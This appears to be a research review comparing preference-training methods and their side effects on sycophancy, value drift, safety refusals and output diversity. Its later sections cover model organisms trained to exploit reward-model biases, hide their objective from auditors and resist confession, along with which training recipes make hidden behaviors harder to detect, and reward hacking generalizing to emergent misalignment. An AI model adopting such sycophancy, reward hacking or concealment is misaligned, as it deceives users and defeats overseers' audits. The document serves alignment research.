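In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) tested whether LoRA makes the KL penalty unnecessary. They trained LLaMA 7B with PPO on two 80 GB GPUs instead of the eight needed for full training. Their rank-8 adapters covered only the attention layers. Together with the critic's output layer, the adapters made up about 0.2% of the model's parameters.

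They compared the results with a released model from AlpacaFarm, a platform for research on training from feedback. AlpacaFarm's developers had trained that model with full PPO. A group of language models judged responses against those of an older OpenAI model. The table also shows the average length of generated biographies and the share of their factual claims that were correct.

| Training | Win rate | Correct claims | Tokens per biography |
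|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 37.0% | 39.7% | 121 |
| Full PPO with a KL penalty | 46.7% | 34.5% | 248 |
| LoRA PPO with a KL penalty | 47.5% | 39.4% | 171 |
| LoRA PPO without a KL penalty | 48.2% | 38.4% | 218 |

Removing the penalty did not lower the win rate. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA itself limits drift by leaving most weights unchanged. They could not test this properly, because they lacked the hardware to run full PPO without the penalty.

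A small adapter can still change a model's outputs a great deal. By step 180, the KL divergence was six times as large without the KL penalty as with the standard penalty. Win rates peaked at intermediate divergences, so the runs still needed early stopping. LoRA did not prevent reward hacking in Santacroce and colleagues' StackExchange runs either, where the model trained with LoRA-PPO learned to repeat its answers despite a KL penalty.

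Sun and colleagues also proposed dropping the reference model to save memory, since their code kept it as a separate copy. When the trainer can recover the reference model by switching off the adapter, removing the penalty saves only a forward pass. TRL's GRPO trainer leaves the penalty off by default, but a researcher using LoRA can turn it on with almost no extra memory.

A similar win rate does not make LoRA and full training equivalent. At nearly the same win rate, the full PPO model made more false claims than the LoRA model with a KL penalty. The full model also wrote longer biographies and trained for fewer steps, so the adapter may not be the cause of the difference.

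*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites more recent evidence that LoRA performs comparably to full training in reinforcement learning, even at very low ranks. One proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning gives the model little information to store, so a small adapter has enough capacity.

Small adapters can change behavior that matters for alignment. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) used DPO with rank-16 adapters and 1,000 preference pairs to reduce the rate of sycophancy from 28% to 2% in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A direct comparison with full training would need separate tuning for each, since Hugging Face recommends a higher learning rate for adapters than for full weights.

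## Whether the methods produce the same behavior from the same preference data

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with PPO, DPO and SimPO on the same preference pairs and measured the opinions the models expressed. The methods changed the models' expressed values by very different amounts, though the training settings probably account for part of the difference.

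### Measuring a model's stance

The test set has 550 questions that call for a judgment, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. A question about whether to stop immigration qualifies, but one about the current rate does not.

The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o labels each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Bhatia and colleagues average the probabilities GPT-4o assigns to the three labels over all the answers on a topic, so the three averages sum to 1. The drift in a stance is its average after a stage of training minus its average before. If support for immigration goes from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift is +0.15.

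Two authors checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers. The measure covers only what a model writes when asked for an opinion and doesn't test how the model would act on that opinion.

### Drift on ordinary preference data

SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of neutral responses about immigration by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Models trained on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, became more supportive of immigration instead.

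Preference training on UltraFeedback came next. Each cell gives the change in support, then the change in opposition.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate action | +0.20 / −0.01 | +0.01 / +0.10 | +0.27 / −0.03 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / 0.00 | +0.02 / +0.10 | +0.18 / −0.01 |
| Abortion | +0.05 / +0.01 | +0.07 / +0.06 | +0.11 / 0.00 |

A rise of 0.27 is hard to dismiss, although Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal. All three methods made the model less neutral, but PPO and SimPO moved it toward support, while DPO moved it mainly toward opposition on climate and immigration. A researcher who used DPO to predict PPO's effect on climate opinions with this dataset would have missed the shift toward support.

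### Drift on pairs that differ in values

The chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback differ mostly in style and seldom in stance. To get a clearer signal, Bhatia and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write two responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. The supporting response is labeled as chosen in one condition and as rejected in the other.

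After SFT on WildChat, training Llama 3 3B to support immigration raised its support by 0.00 with PPO, 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO. Training it to oppose immigration raised its opposition by 0.08 with PPO, 0.46 with DPO and 0.02 with SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values set by SFT, DPO amplifies the chosen stance and SimPO shifts the model's stance modestly.

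Their appendix has figures for all 11 topics. Averaging them gives the mean change in the stance that training was meant to increase.

| Starting model | Target stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, SFT on WildChat | support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B, SFT on WildChat | oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 4B, SFT on WildChat | support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
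| Qwen 3 4B, SFT on WildChat | oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| SFT on Alpaca | support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| SFT on Alpaca | oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

In the last row, PPO moved an Alpaca model further toward opposition than DPO did, which contradicts the idea that PPO preserves values. However, the appendix lists identical drifts for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B in the Alpaca setting. This is almost certainly a copying error, so it is unclear which model these two rows describe.

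The starting models' answers may explain why PPO behaved so differently. PPO can reinforce only answers that the policy samples. A WildChat model mostly writes neutral answers, which may all get similar scores from the reward model. An Alpaca model takes sides more often, so the reward model can distinguish between its answers. Bhatia and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### How far the settings explain the gap

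DPO used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, while PPO and SimPO used $5 \times 10^{-7}$. Adam changes each weight roughly in proportion to the learning rate, so DPO could move the weights up to 20 times as far per update. All three methods made about 890 updates on the constructed pairs. The difference in learning rates could explain much of the gap between DPO and the other two methods.

The paper's sweeps don't rule this out, because they vary other settings:

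- **PPO's KL coefficient.** A smaller coefficient allowed more drift, so the penalty does hold the values in place to some extent.
- **DPO's $\beta$.** Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller $\beta$ kept the model closer to the reference. The derivation of DPO implies the opposite, since $\beta$ is the price of moving away, so this result is hard to interpret.
- **SimPO's margin $\gamma$.** Changing it made little difference. They conclude that SimPO's loss is what limits the drift, because its gradient fades once the chosen response leads by the margin.

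The explanation for SimPO is doubtful, because DPO's gradient also fades, and does so sooner. At the paper's settings, for two 200-token responses that start out equally likely, DPO's gradient falls to 12% of its maximum when the gap between their log-probabilities reaches 20. SimPO averages over tokens, so its gradient falls that far only at a gap of 250.

PPO's stability may also depend on the implementation. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared six training methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. In its safety test, a stronger model wrote the chosen response in each preference pair. After training on these pairs, Llama gave safe answers to more than 95% of prompts about violence with every method except PPO. GRPO, which also trains online, reached 95.6%, so online training does not by itself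 prevent large changes in behavior.

A fairer comparison of values would tune the learning rate for each method or compare the models at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Without that, *Value Drifts* shows that a method that uses less memory can produce different results from PPO at common settings, but not that the loss is the reason.

### Sycophancy learned from neutral pairs

The two responses in each constructed pair in *Value Drifts* express openly different values. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO can also pass on a behavior that hardly appears in the pairs.

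Their test starts with a factual multiple-choice question. After the model answers, the user pushes back, for example by asking whether it is sure. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of correct answers that the model changes to incorrect ones, averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 ways of pushing back. Olmo 3 7B had a rate of 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO, and 33.0% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

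About half of Olmo's preference pairs come from a method called delta learning, in which a large model writes every chosen response and a small model writes every rejected one. The large model, Qwen3 32B, gives in to pushback 13.6% of the time, and the small one, Qwen3 0.6B, 0.6% of the time. DPO on these pairs alone raised Olmo's rate to 38.1%. With the labels reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%. Training on the reversed labels also lowered accuracy on the full benchmark from 56% to 39%, partly because the model often failed to name an option.

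The preference pairs don't appear to encourage sycophancy. Only 4% are conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of these. The assistant doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of those 11. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible for the sycophancy did not reduce it.

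### Why the contrast between teachers matters

Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen response to a prompt and model $R$ writes every rejected one. Given two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\log(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. The reward that best fits the labels therefore favors anything $C$ does more often than $R$, whether or not anyone meant to encourage it. Qwen3 32B gives in more than 20 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, so this reward favors giving in.

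Blank and colleagues tested the idea by training 15 models with DPO on responses from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

They also trained Olmo on its original preference dataset with other losses. The last column gives the small share of answers to the pushback that named no option.

| Training after SFT | Sycophantic agreement | No readable answer |
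|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% | 0.0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6.1% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% |

SFT on the chosen responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did. It trains the model on $C$'s responses but not on how they differ from $R$'s.

Both reference-free methods, ORPO and SimPO, ended with higher rates than DPO. ORPO's result may be high because its learning rate was eight times DPO's. SimPO appears to have used the same learning rate as DPO, and it changed the model more. In *Value Drifts*, DPO changed the model more than SimPO, but with a learning rate 20 times as high. This reversal supports the view that the learning rate caused much of the difference in *Value Drifts*.

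The data had a larger effect than the choice among these losses. With DPO, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 38.1% depending on the teachers. The original DPO data for Tülu 3 8B, another open model, lowered its rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Regenerating the responses to the same prompts with the two Qwen teachers raised it to 27.0%.

Small experiments can miss the effect. Training on 10,000 delta-learning pairs raised Olmo's rate only to 14.3%, compared with 31.1% for 75,000 pairs. Tests in which the user names a specific wrong option can also miss it, because the SFT model already gave in to that pushback 97.5% of the time, which left DPO little room to raise the rate. The trained models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covers only one kind of sycophancy.

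### Whether PPO would pass on the same sycophancy

In theory it would. PPO's reward model trains on the same Bradley-Terry formula, so its best fit is also $\log(p_C/p_R)$. The optimal policy is then the same for PPO and DPO:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 1 and the two Qwen teachers, this formula would raise the chance of giving in from 12.5% to 79%. DPO reached only 38.1%, presumably because the pairs contain almost no pushback and the behavior had to generalize from other prompts.

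With PPO, the behavior would have to generalize twice. First, the reward model would have to learn to score giving in to pushback more highly, even though it can distinguish a 32-billion-parameter model's responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model's by quality alone. Then the policy would have to learn to give in from the scores on its own responses, most of them to prompts without pushback. A weaker effect is therefore plausible. But if the PPO prompts did include pushback, the policy would sample some replies that give in and some that don't, and a reward model that scored giving in more highly would reinforce it directly.

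Blank and colleagues' comparison of losses does not include PPO, so it leaves open whether PPO would pass on the sycophancy. A researcher could test part of this with little compute, since the test needs no critic or live sampling. They would train a reward model on the delta-learning pairs and use it to score replies to pushback, some that keep the correct answer and some that abandon it. If both kinds of reply score equally, PPO is unlikely to pass on the sycophancy through the reward.

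### When DPO causes less sycophancy than SFT

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, also compared SFT with DPO on identical data but got the opposite result. They used LoRA to train four models to answer opinion questions as members of 13 demographic groups would. The chosen reply argued for the group's most common survey answer, and the rejected reply for another option.

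On questions where the groups disagree, the untrained models matched the target group's answer 29.1% of the time. SFT raised this to 37.7% and DPO to 40.6%. DPO also shifted the models less than SFT did toward the clearly harmful forms of sycophancy, such as giving a wrong answer because the user had suggested it.

The source of the replies may explain why these results conflict with those of Blank and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues used one model to write both replies in every pair, so the model's general habits largely cancel in the DPO loss, leaving the difference in opinion. SFT has no rejected reply to subtract, so it teaches those habits along with the opinion. The experiment did not include PPO models.

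Some side effects are more concentrated in the preference data than Olmo's sycophancy. According to Ai2 (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found that preference training made Olmo 3 more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the change to specific pairs in which the chosen response encouraged compliance and the rejected response discouraged it.

### Feedback given before and after the outcome

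PPO and DPO can both learn a bad behavior that the preference labels directly reward. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see a product's features. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and chose the better of two conversations. In the immediate condition, it chose before learning whether the product met the customer's needs; in the hindsight condition, it chose after seeing a simulated outcome.

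The measure of success, true utility, is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product bought lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying $500 when a $400 product would do scores 0.8.

When Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and utility rose.

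They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and tested it on 200 people. Ratings are on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Measure | DPO on immediate feedback | DPO on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

DPO reproduced the failure without live sampling, because the misleading answers and the customer's preference for them were already in the data. The PPO and DPO results come from different base models and evaluators, so they don't show which method makes the problem worse.

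### Sycophancy across training stages

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open models to find when in training sycophancy appears. In each test, they wrote the assistant's first verdict on whether someone's action was morally wrong or acceptable, so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

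Capitulation is the rate at which a model switches after disagreement minus the rate at which it switches after a neutral remark. If a model switches 80% of the time after disagreement and 30% of the time after a neutral remark, its capitulation is 0.5.

Most of the models already capitulated before any SFT or preference training. In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps late in pretraining, when Ai2 began mixing in instruction data. Across 29 training histories, training after pretraining changed capitulation by a median of 0.11, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

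For the Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B, Huang and Cai found that these later stages slightly lowered capitulation, whereas Blank and colleagues found that DPO more than doubled sycophantic agreement. Among other differences between the tests, Blank and colleagues used factual questions that the model had answered correctly, while Huang and Cai used moral verdicts that they had planted. Whether DPO appears to increase sycophancy can therefore depend on the test.

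Huang and Cai also recorded which of their 240 moral questions each model gave in on. They checked how well an earlier checkpoint predicted the released model's pattern, beyond what its behavior without pressure already predicted. A score of 0 means the earlier checkpoint added nothing, and 1 means a perfect prediction.

| Source of the prediction | Score for six released models |
|---|---|
| The model's own DPO checkpoint | 0.85 to 0.98 |
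| The best model trained from the same base by another route | at most 0.44 |
| The shared base model | at most 0.15 |

In most of the models that had a DPO stage, the pattern was largely in place by the end of that stage, and later reinforcement learning changed it little. Five versions of Olmo 3 7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept more of the base model's pattern. On a broader set of pressure prompts, the base scored 0.33 to 0.94 for these versions and 0.09 for the Instruct version. The five versions skipped SFT as well as DPO and trained on different data, so the method may not be the reason.

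Models trained with two methods could therefore have the same average sycophancy but give in on different questions, which a replication that compares only averages would miss. Huang and Cai caution that data, objective and training time all change between successive public checkpoints, so their results show when a change happens but not why.

### Falling probability of chosen responses

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response, an effect that *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. The paper shows that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning, as happened in training meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests.

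The risk is greatest when the two responses are similar. Suppose the chosen response is a polite refusal and the rejected one is a blunt refusal. Lowering the probability of the blunt refusal also lowers the probability of refusing at all. The following numbers are invented.

| Response | Probability before DPO | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (chosen) | 45% | 20% |
| Blunt refusal (rejected) | 45% | 2% |
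| Compliance | 10% | 78% |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, even though the model now usually complies. PPO would sample the compliant answers and, if the reward model scored them low, bring their probability back down.

The data is part of the cause. *Unintentional Unalignment* introduces a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses in a preference pair are. Filtering out the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. A researcher who sees DPO weaken a safety behavior can try this filter before concluding that DPO is unsuitable.

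Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO weakened a safety behavior in Olmo 3 7B. After SFT on the teacher's responses, 95.6% of the model's answers to prompts about violence were safe, but adding DPO on the teacher's pairs reduced this to 63.1%. With KTO and ORPO on the same pairs, the rate stayed above 95%. DPO did not cause a similar drop in Llama. Likelihood displacement is one possible cause of the drop in Olmo.

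### Forgetting under online and offline training

Training on a new task can damage a model's existing abilities and behaviors. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets. Lambert reports an $R^2$ of 0.96 for this relationship across several kinds of SFT and reinforcement learning.

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses and lowers the probability of bad ones. *RL's Razor* compares four methods on science questions to separate these two effects.

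| Training responses | Only raises good responses | Also lowers bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled during training | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed dataset | SFT | SimPO |

At equal performance on the new task, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO had moved much less from the original model than SFT and SimPO. The distance therefore depended more on the source of the responses than on whether the loss lowered the probability of bad ones.

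*Retaining by Doing* (2025) offers an explanation based on the direction of the KL divergence. SFT averages over the target's responses, which pushes the policy to cover all of them, while reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own responses, so it can concentrate on a few good ones. In a toy model with several peaks of probability, which is closer to a language model, reinforcement learning is more robust to forgetting. With a single peak, SFT can forget less, as its broader coverage might suggest.

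These results come from tasks with correct answers, not from models trained with PPO and DPO on human preferences. They do suggest that a comparison of the two methods should control for how far each model moves from its starting point. If the DPO model has moved further than the PPO model, it may have lost an earlier behavior because of that distance, and a DPO run that stays closer to the starting point might preserve it.

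### Output diversity

Several studies find that DPO makes responses to the same prompt more alike than PPO does. *GDPO* (2024) compares the methods by scoring how much the responses differ in meaning.

| Method | Diversity | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.6 | 75 |
| PPO | 51.2 | 80 |
| DPO | 35.3 | 176 |
| IPO | 32.1 | 248 |
| CPO | 55.9 | 278 |
| SLiC | 55.4 | 270 |

CPO and SLiC also train offline on preference pairs, yet their outputs were as diverse as those from SFT, so offline training alone can't explain DPO's low diversity score. Length doesn't explain it either, since the CPO and SLiC models produced the longest responses.

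Karouzos and colleagues had each model summarize 500 texts 16 times each and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between summaries of the same text. SFT scored 0.46, ORPO 0.32 and DPO 0.24. When a teacher model wrote the chosen responses, PPO and GRPO scored 0.22 and 0.25, while the offline methods fell to 0.07 or 0.08. About 10% of the summaries from models trained on teacher-written pairs followed one of the teacher's stock templates, close to the teacher's own rate. The share was 0.2% in human-written summaries.

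Studies disagree on whether DPO or ORPO produces more diverse responses. Hong and colleagues found that ORPO's responses to a single prompt were more alike than DPO's, the reverse of this result. Results also depend on how diversity is measured. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) takes quality into account and finds that preference-trained models produce more outputs that are both valid and distinct than SFT models do, although their valid outputs are more repetitive.

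Karouzos and colleagues found that their models also differed in how well they handled a new kind of text. They trained Llama on preferences about Reddit summaries and then tested it on news articles, using a judge model to compare each summary with a human-written one.

| Method | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
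| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |

DPO looks twice as good as PPO on Reddit posts, the text it trained on, but the three methods scored within two points of each other on news. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as over-specialized because its score drops by 32 points from Reddit to news, but the size of that drop reflects its high score on Reddit. PPO scored 15 points lower on Reddit than the SFT model it started from, which suggests a poorly tuned run.

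## Alignment experiments repeated with cheaper training

The comparisons so far gave several training methods the same preference data. In practice, a small group often starts from a published experiment that used reinforcement learning and tries to repeat it with a method that needs less memory. The copy can fall short in several ways, so it should pass three tests:

1. The behavior appears, at a rate close to the original's.
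2. It spreads to situations outside the training data in the same way.
3. It responds alike to the tools that researchers use to study it, such as interrogation, interpretability methods and countermeasures.

Suppose reinforcement learning trains a model to praise bad poems, and the model then praises bad business plans too, without further training. A copy trained on examples of praise for bad poems might also praise bad poems but judge business plans honestly. A filter that catches flattery about poems would then seem to fix the problem completely when tested on the copy, but the original would still praise bad business plans.

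### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. They then asked other researchers to find out what was wrong with the model. The training had three steps:

1. They made up 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on 522,670 synthetic documents describing them. On multiple-choice questions about the documents, the average probability it gave to the correct answer was 90%, compared with 42% for the original Haiku.
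2. They fine-tuned it on about 74,000 responses, many of which exploit one or more of 47 biases. They removed conversations in which any of the other five could have applied.
3. They ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In place of a real reward model, another language model checked each response for the 47 biases. This step also trained the model to conceal its objective.

The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity.

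| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After SFT | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning rewarded the held-out biases, yet the model exploited them more after each stage. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general objective rather than separate habits. Reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploitation by 11 points for the held-out biases and only 4 points for the trained ones, so a cheaper method that matched it only on the trained biases would miss most of its effect.

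Another test used biases that the model had never seen. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which described a new bias, and a question about a different one. After training, the model was more likely to adopt a preference if the article attributed it to reward models rather than to another group, such as mathematicians.

Four teams then audited the model without knowing how it had been made. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective, after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth could only chat with the model and failed to find the objective after more than 70 researcher-hours. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

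The three teams that succeeded all did so by finding the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the pretraining sample. The model was trained on these documents before reinforcement learning, so a replica trained on the same documents, with only the later training changed, might be about as easy to audit this way.

### The copy trained with DPO

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents, but replaced the later SFT and reinforcement learning with DPO. They did this because reinforcement learning can require complex infrastructure and has limited open-source support.

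For each prompt, they sampled six responses from the model they had trained on the documents, four with an instruction to exploit the biases and two without it. A language model counted the biases each response exploited. The two responses with the highest counts became the chosen ones, and the two with the lowest became the rejected ones. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, leaving the instruction out of the prompts. Sampling with the instruction had already produced examples of exploitation that the policy would otherwise have had to find by trial and error.

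The Llama copy reproduced part of the original Haiku model's generalization. DPO increased Llama's exploitation of the five held-out biases as well as the trained ones, but Llama did less well than Haiku on new biases described in the prompt. In Haiku, the gap between exploitation of biases attributed to reward models and exploitation of those attributed to others grew by 11 percentage points over training. In Llama, it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

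Sheshadri and colleagues also tried SFT on the high-scoring responses alone. It increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones to below its level before this stage. They suggest that imperfect filtering could be the cause. One of the held-out biases in the original experiment is a preference for color words in Spanish responses. If the filter misses a Spanish conversation in which no response mentions a color, SFT on that conversation teaches the model to write Spanish without color words. In DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both lack color words, so the omission largely cancels, leaving the difference between exploiting biases and not exploiting them.

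If that explanation is right, DPO's advantage over SFT depends on the filter. In the original experiment, SFT raised the held-out rate from 20% to 34%, which supports this reading.

The two models differed most clearly under two techniques that get a model to write as someone other than the assistant. Marks and colleagues found that the original revealed information about the biases in 11 of 900 samples (1.2%) when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 57 of 500 (11.4%) when it continued a text that described the assistant from outside. Both rates were close to zero for the finished Llama copy.

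The smaller of these differences could be chance. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times. If those runs are the whole sample, a model with a true rate of 1.2% would have about a 30% chance of revealing nothing in all 100. For a model with a true rate of 11.4%, the chance would be about 1 in 180,000, so the difference in the outside description is real.

Both techniques still worked on the copy after the DPO stage that taught it to exploit the biases, so DPO is not the obvious cause. They stopped working after a further DPO stage that trained it to conceal its objective, but the data for that stage differed from the original's, and so did the base model. The original also put a marker before each synthetic document to stop the model from reciting the documents in ordinary text. The copy had no marker, which should have made it reveal more. These differences make it impossible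 to tell what reinforcement learning would have done to the same Llama model.

Someone who evaluated these techniques only on the copy would conclude that they don't work, even though at least one appears to work on the original. Direct questioning would not have revealed this difference, because the original discussed the biases in only about 3% of responses to held-out hostile prompts, and the copy in almost none.

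The interpretability results were more encouraging. Using an ordinary SAE for Llama, Sheshadri and colleagues found a feature that was active when the copy exploited many different biases and when it read the synthetic documents. However, in the original Llama, the same feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text. They did not run a blind game, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognized what the feature meant.

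### How AuditBench trained its 56 models

A single model with one hidden objective is a narrow basis for judging auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 models, built from Llama 3.3 70B without any reinforcement learning. The models combine 14 behaviors, such as flattery, deference to mistaken users and hidden loyalty to a country, with two ways of teaching the behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess it.

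Half the models were trained with SFT on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behavior. The other half were trained with SFT on 40,000 documents describing a fictional model with the behavior. Both groups used rank-64 adapters. A second adapter, trained with either SFT or KTO, was meant to discourage confessions. SFT only trains the model to imitate responses that hide the behavior, while KTO also lowers the probability of responses that reveal it.

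An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Averaged over all the auditing tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and were trained with SFT not to confess. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from conversations and were trained with KTO.

How much the tools helped also depended on the training. The table compares an investigator that could only chat with one that also had an interpretability tool. Results for the second are averaged over five such tools.

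| Behavior learned from | Training against confessions | Change in success with an interpretability tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | SFT | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

All four recipes take little compute, and all produced models that show the behavior. But a researcher would recommend interpretability tools after using only the first recipe and advise against them after using only the last. The AuditBench paper warns that a benchmark built on one training recipe can create false confidence in a tool. Without models trained by reinforcement learning for comparison, the results can't show which of the four recipes comes closest to reinforcement learning.

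### Interpretability tools on models with equal behavior rates

The AuditBench models differ in how strongly they show their behavior, and strong behavior may be easier to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) reduced this difference in their own models, which had about 1 billion parameters. They trained each model to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven methods, including SFT on conversations, SFT on documents and DPO, and adjusted the amount of training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Nearly all the rates were within 6 percentage points of that of a common reference model.

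The models were designed to appear to behave alike, but interpretability tools gave very different results depending on the training method. A method that produced the easiest model to interpret for one quirk could produce one of the hardest for another. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order made little difference, so chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the differences.

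Szablewski and colleagues rebuilt the DPO stage of the open model OLMo 2 with the quirk mixed into the original preference data. In one of the more consistent findings, the resulting models were among the hardest to read with two of the four tools, activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's internal activity) and steering (which amplifies the internal changes that training caused). Adding the quirk afterward, as most researchers do, often made it easier to find.

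They also found a way to make the test harder with little compute. They had a trained model write responses that show its quirk, then trained a different base model on those responses with SFT. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases in these student models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models. When the teacher had learned the quirk through DPO, the rate in students was 5.6%. The student is never trained on the artificial data used to train the teacher, which may be why it carries fewer traces of that data.

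SFT can also damage a model in ways that distort an audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 released models that other researchers had trained with SFT to follow hidden decision rules. These models retained 86% of the base model's chat score, and their step-by-step reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. Retraining with DPO on the same rules largely fixed both problems. However, the released models had learned to answer with a single word, so their training data may have contributed to the damage.

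In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used either SFT or DPO to teach Llama 3.1 8B demographic biases in medical questions. The DPO models kept more of the base model's medical accuracy for all three biases. They also tried scaling down the finished adapter in one DPO model. Multiplying the adapter's effect by 0.8 left the bias at its original rate and moved the model closer to the base model in other respects, but smaller values eventually weakened the bias too much. Scaling requires no further training or extra memory.

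They recommend DPO over SFT for building model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. This is sensible advice for avoiding side effects, but it doesn't prove that DPO can substitute for reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning also kept models close to their starting point, but SimPO did not. Staying close to the base model also has no predictable effect on audits. Among the models with a racial bias, an interpretability tool detected more of the bias in those with higher medical accuracy, but among the models with a gender bias, it detected less in those with better chat quality.

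### Reward hacking reproduced without a critic

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also began misbehaving in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The experiment used Anthropic's own models and training environments, so outsiders could not repeat it exactly.

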